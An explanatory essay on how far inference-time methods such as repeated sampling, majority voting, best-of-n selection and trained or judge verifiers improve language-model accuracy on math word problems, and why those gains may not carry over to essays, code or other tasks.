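# Why inference-time gains on math word problems may overstate the gains available on other tasks

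## What does it mean to say that extra sampling is worth a larger model?

A large language model is a program that writes text one short piece, or token, at a time. It picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so it may give different answers if asked the same question twice. A model gets most of its abilities during training, a long and expensive computation that sets its internal numbers, called parameters. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Inference-time methods use extra computation to answer a question without changing the model. The simplest is to have the model answer the question many times and then submit one of the answers.

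On math problems with short answers, extra sampling helps so much that researchers have compared the benefit to using a larger model. A small model given a hundred attempts has matched a model nearly thirty times its size given one. This equivalence matters to people who forecast AI progress or write rules for the largest training runs. If it held for every task, anyone with a modest model and the time to sample from it repeatedly could reach abilities that otherwise take an enormous training run. But it may hold only for the kind of problem on which researchers first measured it.

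### A word problem and two test sets

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem about a kennel with three German Shepherds and two Bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a Bulldog eats 3, and the task is to find how many kilograms the dogs need in a week. One of the paper's models solved it correctly: the German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 21, and 21 × 7 = 147. Another model multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7, added the results and got 49. A third counted only one dog of each breed and got 56. Each solution ends with a line giving the final number. A grading program compares that number with the answer key and ignores the reasoning.

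The kennel problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI commissioned from human writers. About 7,500 are for training models and 1,319 are for testing them. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much harder set, MATH, drawn from high-school mathematics competitions in the United States. It has 12,500 problems, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different groups of two he can choose (the answer is 7). Many others are algebra or geometry problems without a story, but their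 final answers are also short, and each solution marks its answer with a box so that a program can find it. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to university students, one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Many later tests use a subset of 500 problems, MATH-500.

### Five answers to the kennel problem

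*Single-attempt accuracy* is the share of tasks a model gets right when it answers once. Suppose a model works the kennel problem five times and gets 147, 49, 147, 56 and 147, where 147 is correct. These samples suggest that a single attempt at this problem would succeed about three times in five.

*Coverage*, also called pass@n, is the share of tasks on which at least one of n sampled answers is correct. The kennel problem counts as covered, and would even if four of the five answers had been wrong. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that gets a problem right one time in five therefore has an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts.

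Coverage alone is of little use to someone who does not know the answer, because even if one of ten solutions is correct, they still have to pick it out. *Selection* means choosing which sampled answer to submit. *Majority voting*, or self-consistency, submits the most frequent final answer, which here is 147, with three votes. *Best-of-n*, or reranking, submits the sample that a scoring model rates highest, so it could pick 147 even if only one sample gave that answer. The scoring model is one kind of *verifier*, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a sampled answer without seeing the answer key. A person who reworks the sum by hand is also a verifier. Coverage limits both voting and best-of-n, because neither can submit an answer that no sample contains.

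### The experiment that set the exchange rate

In 2021 language models were poor at math problems. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models of the GPT-3 family, training them a little further on the GSM8K training problems. The version with 6 billion parameters then solved 20.6% of the test problems in a single attempt. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated that solving 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model had. Hendrycks and colleagues got single-attempt scores between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH and estimated that reaching 40% would take 10³⁵ parameters. Relying on larger models looked hopeless, so Cobbe and colleagues looked for another method.

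They trained a verifier. They first fine-tuned a model to write solutions, stopping after two passes through the training problems. Further passes kept raising its single-attempt accuracy but made its samples too similar, so coverage at 100 attempts fell sharply. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 training problems, and they labeled each of these about 750,000 solutions "correct" or "incorrect" by its final number alone. From these labels, a second copy of the model learned to estimate the probability that a given solution is right. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the one the verifier scored highest was the answer. In the terms above, this is best-of-n with n = 100.

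With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model and its verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues described the gain as roughly equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. Both models could use a calculator for arithmetic, and both scores are averages over three runs. In a summary for the public, OpenAI reported that its system with a verifier scored 55%, nearly twice the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems.

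The verifier brought no benefit when the set of training problems was small. Accuracy rose as the number of samples grew to 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly, which a longer search is more likely to find. They also found that a large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse rules of thumb instead of checking the reasoning closely. Rules of thumb learned from arithmetic solutions might be of little use on other material, though Cobbe and colleagues expected the method to extend to mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning.

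### From model size to training compute

Model size is a rough measure, since two models of equal size can differ greatly in how much computation went into training them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score with the method in use. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the method would need to reach the same score. The gain is the ratio of the two:

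compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain is 5 if a model with the method does as well as a model without it that was trained with five times as much compute. The definition assumes that both models make the best use of their training compute.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with a method beat a larger one without it, because the ratio between the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. The GPT-3 models suit this well because OpenAI trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. From the Cobbe result, Davidson and colleagues derived a gain above 26. Cobbe and colleagues gave a figure of 30 for the same pair of models. Dividing 175 billion parameters by 6 billion gives about 29, which rounds up to 30. Dividing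 by 6.7 billion, the size Davidson and colleagues give elsewhere for a GPT-3 model of this class, gives 26.

Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the compute that had gone into the original model. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that using it takes 200 times as much computation per problem as producing a single answer, as one would expect if the system has to write 100 solutions and then score all 100. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the small model with its verifier needs about seven times as much computation per problem as the 175-billion-parameter model needs for its one answer. Someone with a few hard questions would gladly accept the extra computation, but a company that answers millions of questions a day might do better to train the larger model.

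The second limitation, which matters more here, is that a compute-equivalent gain is specific to the benchmark on which it was measured. More training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas a verifier trained on math solutions, as Davidson and colleagues point out, improves it only at math. They also warn that researchers tend to publish results on test sets on which their methods do well, so the highest gains may not transfer to other data. Their own estimates differ enormously across methods and tests. The figure of 26 times the training compute therefore applies only to GPT-3 on GSM8K in 2021.

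### Where word problems stand now

The 2021 result depended on room for improvement that has nearly gone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports scores of 97.0% on the full GSM8K test set for both the Sonnet and Opus models from an older generation of Anthropic's Claude family, and 93.6% for the smaller Haiku. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, measured 97.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged over three runs. On MATH-500, the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4% in January 2026, xAI's Grok 4 at 96.2% and GPT-5 at 96.0%. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the set. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scores 44.4% on the same leaderboard, above the score that was expected to require 10³⁵ parameters under the old extrapolation. Some of the progress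 may be memorization, because the problems have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

A model that is right 97% of the time can gain at most three points from sampling, while the GPT-3 model at 20.6% could in principle have gained nearly eighty. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 in a single attempt, 99.2% with three samples and 99.6% with fifteen, a gain of 1.6 points for about fifteen times the tokens. Loo used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of taking a majority vote. Vals AI gives an experimental version of the same model 95.2% in a single attempt, so the choice of grader and test conditions can shift the score by more than fifteen samples do. However, going from 2% wrong to 0.4% wrong removes four-fifths of the errors, which could justify the extra tokens where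 mistakes have serious consequences.

Some of the remaining errors come from defective questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) started with 300 GSM8K questions and checked by hand those on which at least one leading model's answer differed from the expected one. They removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise defective. The best models of early 2025 made genuine mistakes on one to three of the remaining 274, so no method of selecting answers could have raised their scores by more than about one percentage point.

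Researchers now test models on harder contests, and scores there are rising too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which presents the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scores 92.3% on newer competition problems with a final answer, ten points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.4.

### The hypothesis

Models have little room left to improve on GSM8K and MATH, so the large gains once measured there matter mainly as a guide to other work, such as writing, programming, or tasks in which a model takes many actions in a row. The hypothesis is that the same methods yield less on those tasks than the math results suggest. This is open to challenge, because Davidson and colleagues class majority voting and best-of-n among the fairly general techniques and note that one could train verifiers for many subjects besides math.

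The case for the hypothesis rests on three properties of math word problems. The first is that their answers are short and discrete. Two correct solutions to the kennel problem may be worded differently, but both end in 147, so a program can count them as the same answer. MATH needed only a short set of extra rules to match equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2, or the same factors in a different order.

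Solutions to math word problems are easy to check. Cobbe and colleagues could label 750,000 of them for their verifier by comparing each final number with the correct answer, without anyone reading the reasoning. Labeling that many essays would require people to read them.

Correctness is also clear. If the answer is 147, no reasonable grader would accept 146. Even GSM8K doesn't fully meet this standard. One question that Vendrow and colleagues threw out has no right answer, because it begins with ten stalls of cows and ends with twenty.

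## Why does a short, single answer suit voting so well?

Majority voting needs neither a trained verifier nor an answer key, only a way to tell when two samples give the same answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method at Google. It has five steps:

1. The model writes many solutions to the same problem. Wang and colleagues used 40.
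2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution. The prompt contains worked examples that end in "The answer is" and a number, so the model's own solutions usually end that way too, and the program reads the first number after those words.
3. The program puts the answers into a standard form, so that 147 and 147.0 count as the same.
4. It counts how often each answer occurs.
5. It submits the most frequent one.

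Voting compares only final answers, so it depends on extracting each answer and putting it into a standard form. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define voting only for answers that a program can put into a standard form, and they exclude solutions without a readable answer from the vote. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, used two methods to extract answers from the same solutions to MATH-500 problems, written by a small Qwen model. With a parser that handles mathematical notation, voting accuracy was 54.9%. With a program that accepted only the last boxed expression, 36.5% of the solutions had no usable answer and voting accuracy fell to 37.4%.

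### The most probable answer wins

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that, with enough independent samples, voting submits the answer the model is most likely to give. If each sample gives the most probable answer with probability p and some rival answer with a lower probability q, the expected lead over the rival after n samples is n(p − q) votes. This lead grows in proportion to n, while the typical random variation around it grows only with the square root of n, so the chance that the rival finishes ahead falls toward zero. The same is true of every other rival, as long as their number is finite and no two answers tie for most probable.

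As more samples are drawn, voting accuracy on a question approaches 100% if the correct answer is the most probable one, and 0% if any wrong answer is more probable.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors over six wrong answers at 10% each. In 101 samples, the correct answer gets about 40 votes on average and each wrong answer about 10, and a wrong answer comes first less than one time in a thousand. On a yes/no question with the same 40% accuracy, the other 60% all goes to a single wrong answer. The correct answer then wins about 27% of the time with nine votes and about 2% of the time with 101. Single-attempt accuracy and coverage are the same in both cases, so neither is enough to predict whether voting will help.

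Even with only a few votes, voting works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another. Gui and colleagues consider drawing nine answers at random from a pool of 20, eight of which are correct, and taking a vote. The correct answer wins 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

Voting tends to suit math problems because wrong answers scatter. In the kennel problem, one slip led to 49 and another to 56. Wang and colleagues based their method on the idea that correct solutions reach the same number by different routes, while faulty ones are less likely to agree. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match, using two sizes of Qwen3. Qwen3 can work as a reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to write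 long reasoning before it answers. On AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, two wrong answers matched 26% of the time for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, they matched 77% and 74% of the time. If errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would match only a third of the time, so most errors usually fall on one wrong option.

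Adding more options does not solve this problem. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, the figures were 75% and 77%. The problem also occurs in math, where about half of the pairs of wrong answers on MATH-500 matched.

### Nothing to count in an essay

Suppose a model writes 40 essays on the causes of the French Revolution. No two match word for word, so each gets one vote and the result is a 40-way tie. Picking one at random gives an essay no better, on average, than a single attempt would, and takes 40 times the compute. A program could extract a thesis from each essay and count those, but the vote would then select a thesis without measuring how well any of the essays argues for it.

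Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, although they note that a good measure of whether two texts agree could extend it to free text. Numbers suit voting because wrong solutions can produce many different numbers, while correct solutions all produce the same one. On a yes/no question, all wrong solutions give the same answer, and good essays differ from one another.

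### Gains on arithmetic and on other short answers

Wang and colleagues compared a vote among 40 answers with a single answer built by taking the most probable token at every step. They tested four models on arithmetic, commonsense questions and several other language tasks. The table gives results for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The last column shows the gain divided by the single answer's error rate, because a model that is already right most of the time has less to gain.

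| Test | Form of the answer | Single answer | 40 votes | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | number | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | number | 79.0% | 86.6% | 7.6 | 36% |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | number | 74.0% | 81.9% | 7.9 | 30% |
| AQuA (algebra) | five options | 35.8% | 48.3% | 12.5 | 19% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | yes or no | 75.3% | 81.6% | 6.3 | 26% |
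| ARC-Challenge (school science) | multiple choice | 85.2% | 88.7% | 3.5 | 24% |
| CommonsenseQA (commonsense) | multiple choice | 79.0% | 80.7% | 1.7 | 8% |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | three labels | 81.0% | 88.4% | 7.4 | 39% |
| RTE (the same task) | two labels | 79.1% | 86.3% | 7.2 | 34% |

The table appears at first to support the hypothesis that math overstates the gains available on other tasks. Voting added 17.9 points on GSM8K and between 1.7 and 6.3 on the commonsense and school-science tests. SVAMP and CommonsenseQA are the fairest pair to compare because PaLM started at 79.0% on both. Voting removed 36% of the errors on SVAMP and 8% on CommonsenseQA.

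On the two sentence-comparison tests, which involve no arithmetic and have only two or three possible answers, voting still removed about as large a share of the errors as on SVAMP. A small answer set is a handicap only on questions where the model's most frequent answer is wrong, and PaLM apparently had few of those on these tests. Weaker models can even gain more on multiple-choice science questions than on math word problems. An early GPT-3 version in the same experiments gained 10.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 8.8 on GSM8K.

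A short open answer does not guarantee a gain either. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested eight votes on models with two to four billion parameters. One task, unscrambling letters into an English word, has a short answer that is easy to compare. Voting lowered accuracy by one to three points for three of the four models and raised it by less than a point for the other. These changes are small enough to be chance, but none of the models had a gain close to the one on GSM8K. Two of the same models gained about seven points on the algebra problems of AQuA.

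### Lucky guesses

A short answer is also easier to hit by luck, which inflates coverage. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solves 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, but its coverage reached 57% with 10,000 attempts (Brown and colleagues, 2024). *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of such a rise guessing could explain. It used the most common final answers in the MATH training set as guesses for every test problem, without looking at the problem. The top 1,000 answers included the correct one for 73% of the test problems.

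Every Pythia model that Yona and colleagues examined, up to 12 billion parameters, did worse than this list. They also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the correct final answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one, about two cyclists riding toward each other, the model invented a distance, set up an equation that did not follow from the problem, solved it incorrectly and still arrived at the correct answer, 5 miles.

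Stronger models beat the list, but by less than their coverage suggests. Llama-3-70B covered 97% of the problems with 1,000 samples, while ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%. Guessing from the list, without reading the problem, could therefore provide most of the coverage gained after the tenth sample.

Yona and colleagues found the same effect outside math when they repeated the test on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, with a separate list for each type of fact. With enough attempts, the list again overtook repeated sampling. It works wherever the answers come from a small set in which some are much more common than others. Essays and proofs can't be guessed from such a list, so coverage after hundreds of attempts at math problems is a poor guide to what the same number of attempts would achieve on an essay or proof.

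These results measure coverage and are of little use for judging voting. The list would score very badly if limited to one answer, because its single best guess is the same for every problem. It also has an advantage over sampling because its 1,000 guesses are all different, while a model repeats answers. The problem is worst for weak models and very large numbers of attempts. Brown and colleagues found valid reasoning in over 90% of the 105 correct GSM8K solutions they checked from the much stronger Llama-3-8B.

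### Why more votes can lower accuracy

More votes raise accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is correct. On other questions they lower it, because a single attempt is sometimes right by luck, while a larger vote is more likely to select the most common wrong answer. A test usually contains both kinds of question, so its average score can rise and then fall as the number of votes increases.

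Suppose half the questions on a yes/no test are easy and half are hard, and a model answers the easy ones correctly 85% of the time and the hard ones 40% of the time. Its single-attempt accuracy is 62.5%. With three votes, accuracy rises to 93.9% on the easy questions and falls to 35.2% on the hard ones, for an average of 64.6%. With 101 votes, accuracy is nearly 100% on the easy questions and about 2% on the hard ones, and the average falls to 51%.

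The proof by Chen and colleagues explains the timing. For a question with two possible answers and single-attempt accuracy p, going from an odd number n of votes to n + 2 changes the expected accuracy in proportion to

(2p − 1) × [p(1 − p)]^((n+1)/2)

The first factor is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below. The second shrinks as votes accumulate, fastest when p is far from one half. Accuracy on the easy questions, where p is 85%, therefore rises mostly over the first few votes, while accuracy on the hard questions, where p is 40%, keeps falling over dozens more, so overall accuracy can rise at first and fall later. If p is only slightly above one half on the easy questions and far below it on the hard ones, overall accuracy can instead fall first and then recover. Chen and colleagues found both patterns in simulations.

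They also found in practice that accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000. They had GPT-3.5 judge 500 factual claims, each with four possible verdicts. On one claim the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so voting settled on it. On another it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, and with enough votes the wrong verdict always won.

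An average can hide much of this damage. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the average from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% and 66% of the questions respectively. Large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses. Choosing the best number of votes separately for each question would have raised the averages to 48.6% and 44.0%, but that choice requires the answer key. Agreement among the samples was little help, since the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time on the questions where Llama's samples agreed most.

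GSM8K and MATH now favor voting because current models get most of the questions right, leaving few on which extra votes do harm. A harder math test would have more such questions for the same models, so voting's advantage on GSM8K and MATH comes from how easy the questions are as well as from the form of the answer.

### What voting adds to reasoning models

The 2022 gains came from models that made frequent arithmetic mistakes. Reasoning models make far fewer, but voting still helps them on hard contests. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared single attempts with a vote among 512 attempts on several open models. On AIME 2025, voting raised accuracy from 71.7% to 80.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 91.8% to 97.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 78.9%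 to 92.9% for gpt-oss-120b. Each contest has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth more than three percentage points.

Fu and colleagues also found gains outside math. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, voting raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 62.8% to 72.5%, above the 68.9% that Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, scored in a single attempt. The small GPT-3 model with its verifier had similarly overtaken a larger model on word problems. The DeepSeek and Qwen models also differ in training, so their scores don't show exactly how much voting can make up for size. Qwen3-32B itself gained only 3.3 points from voting on GPQA, less than on any of the four math contests in the comparison.

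Althoubi looked at whether reasoning itself weakens voting. Across eight models, eight votes on MATH-500 added an average of 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. However, the reasoning models already scored about 95% in a single attempt, and voting removed a quarter of the errors left after a single attempt in both groups. On harder tests, the reasoning models gained more than the others: 9.2 points against 4.7 on AIME, and 5.3 against 3.5 on GPQA Diamond.

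When Althoubi turned on reasoning in the same Qwen3 model, its wrong answers were more often the same, which makes them harder to outvote. But the share of questions on which most samples were wrong also fell, from 37% to 14% on average across five tests and two model sizes.

A lack of room for improvement may also explain a result that seems to favor the hypothesis. Loo reports that 20 samples improved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by only 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. Loo describes the model as already near its ceiling there, so the result is weak evidence of how voting would do on harder questions of this type.

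Most of the benefit comes from the first few votes. Fu and colleagues note that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 with 512 votes took 100 million extra tokens. Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 votes to 17 on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, added between 0.2 and 0.6 points for recent reasoning models. Voting accuracy also levels off below coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports 78.4% accuracy with 16 votes on recent competition problems, compared with 87.7% coverage for the same number of samples.

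## What does checking add, and what happens when the check is imperfect?

Voting leaves a gap between accuracy and coverage because it cannot select a correct answer that few samples agree on. To close that gap, a system needs some kind of check that can recognize such an answer.

### Grading with a key and checking without one

People often call math word problems "checkable", which can refer to either grading or checking. Grading compares an answer with a key, which the person running the test has. Checking decides whether an answer is right without the key, and a system has to do this whenever it selects among its own samples. For example, a system that has sampled 147, 49 and 56 for the kennel problem has no key to compare them with.

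GSM8K and MATH are therefore easy to grade, but neither has an exact check at inference time, which is a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. A model can sometimes check its answer by substituting it back into an equation. On the kennel problem, it can only redo the sum, and it may make the same mistake again.

Formal proofs do have an exact check. When a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The checker needs no answer key, so a system can use it to select among its attempts, just as a tester uses it for grading. The MiniF2F problem set includes 130 MATH problems restated in Lean, and a model working on these versions has an exact check that it lacks on the originals. However, the check covers only the formal statement, so if someone mistranslates the problem, the checker will accept a valid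 proof of the wrong statement.

Computer programs fall in between. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its fault.

### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much coverage thousands of attempts can add. They gave open models of the time up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems, 128 MATH problems, the 130 Lean problems and a set of programming-contest problems called CodeContests. On a fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix reported faults in real software projects, they allowed 250 attempts, each a whole session of reading and editing files.

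Coverage rose on all five tasks, and over much of the range each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. But none of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, although even the tiny Pythia-160M covered more than half of the MATH problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training, but lucky guesses on MATH may also help explain the difference.

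For GSM8K and MATH, Brown and colleagues also tried selecting an answer without the answer key, using majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and voting weighted by those scores. All three methods leveled off at around 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the selection method that improved most over that range went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalyzed the same samples and found that voting stays near 43%.

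The later samples raise coverage by solving problems on which correct answers are rare, perhaps one in several hundred. To select such an answer, a reward model has to score it above hundreds of wrong ones. A better verifier would still have had valid solutions to find. On GSM8K problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, human readers judged the reasoning valid in 11 of 15 solutions marked correct, and three of the other four answered a question with a wrong answer key.

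Making many attempts with an automatic check greatly improved results on SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model also cost less than one with GPT-4o ($10.80 in total, compared with $39) and fixed more of the faults (29.6%, compared with 24.0%). Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the results still show how much repeated attempts can help when an automatic check is available.

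The 56% is a coverage figure, however, because the tests used to pick out a successful attempt were the same ones used to grade it. It shows what the model could achieve when those tests are available, but a developer fixing a newly reported fault often has to write them first. Brown and colleagues also found problems with the tests themselves. For 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

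Even so, these results count against one reason for the hypothesis, which is that math word problems are unusually easy to grade. Easy grading did not help the system choose among its samples. On tasks with a good automatic check, thousands of attempts can help more than they do on word problems.

### Deriving the precision ceiling

Most verifiers accept some wrong answers, and Iyengar derives a formula for how much this hurts performance. The formula applies to a single problem that a model gets right with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t, the true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false acceptance rate. The system draws n independent samples and submits one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

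The probability that a sample is both correct and accepted is

a = tp

Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the samples, and the verifier accepts a fraction f of them, so the probability that it accepts a sample at all is

s = a + f(1 − p)

The chance that it accepts at least one of n samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. An accepted sample is correct with probability a/s, regardless of how many others the verifier accepts. Multiplying the two gives

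probability of success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Drawing more samples brings the second factor close to 1 but leaves the first unchanged. The ratio a/s is therefore the precision ceiling, the highest accuracy that more sampling can reach with this verifier. With an exact check, f is zero, so s equals a and the ceiling is 100%.

Suppose p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Then a = 0.27, the wrong answers add 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and s = 0.34. The ceiling is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, all with t = 0.9.

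| Single-attempt accuracy | False acceptance rate | Coverage with 10 samples | Success with 10 samples | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 97% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 40% | 97% | 49% | 49% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 25% | 32% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 40% | 36% | 90% |

The same verifier that raises accuracy from 30% to 79% on one problem raises it only from 5% to 32% on a harder one. Checking multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by t/f, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here that ratio is 9, so odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, while odds of 1 to 19 become only 9 to 19. On hard problems, a verifier therefore has to accept a much smaller share of wrong answers to reach the same accuracy.

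Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. With a verifier and a record of how often a related model had solved each problem, dividing the attempts better raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain remained when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong answers. Most of the reward models Bae tested on hard problems barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

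The ceiling also equals p + p(1 − p)(t − f)/s. The second term is the most that checking can add to single-attempt accuracy, and it is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often (t = f). Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, find the same dependence on t − f by treating selection as turning one probability distribution into another.

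The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a test's average accuracy for p can badly overstate coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If they were all equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The formula also assumes samples are independent, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers may make it less accurate, especially with many samples.

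### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n submits the highest-scoring answer rather than accepting or rejecting each one. With many samples, its accuracy depends on what share of the very highest-scoring answers are correct, which can be higher or lower than the share among all the answers a verifier would accept. A few wrong answers with extremely high scores can therefore lower accuracy when there are many samples, as Cobbe and colleagues found beyond 400 samples.

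Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that this can happen even when a reward model's average error is small. The average mostly reflects the answers that the language model usually gives, so the error on a rare answer can still be large. They construct cases in which best-of-n loses at least an amount that grows with the square root of the number of samples, up to a limit. Majority voting again does badly when wrong answers are more common than the correct one. These are worst cases, so they don't show what usually happens.

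Their remedy is to discard rare answers and choose the highest-scoring answer among the rest. In their experiments on math problems, this method did better than both voting and best-of-n. But it requires counting how often each answer occurs, and their analysis assumes a single correct answer, neither of which is possible with an essay.

A verifier may not need to count matching answers. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier to evaluate all the sampled answers together, using the numbers that the language model computes internally as it writes them. With 64 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the verifier selected a correct answer on 58.7% of problems from AMC 12, an American high-school contest, compared with 55.2% for the best of the other methods.

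Kim and colleagues then took the program that decides whether two answers are the same and replaced its decisions with coin flips. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, this lowered the accuracy of a score-weighted vote from 32.1% to 24.6%, about what the model achieves in a single attempt. The new verifier, which they retrained with the same random decisions, fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%. This suggests that trained verifiers could still help where nobody can match answers reliably. But they judged correctness by comparing final answers with a key, so training still relied on short answers even though selection no longer did.

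### Judge models on math and science

Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight judge models, which are general language models prompted to grade or compare answers. The verdicts covered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500 and to 646 GPQA science questions. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct MATH-500 answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. That 50.7% false acceptance rate is higher than any in the table above.

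On MATH-500, taking the majority vote of nine judge calls raised acceptance of correct answers (t) to 95.5%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers (f) to 53.4%. The ceiling depends on t/f, so extra calls lower it when they increase f by a larger factor than t, as they did here. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so adding judges mostly repeated the same mistakes. The effect on the system's final answers was negligible, between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

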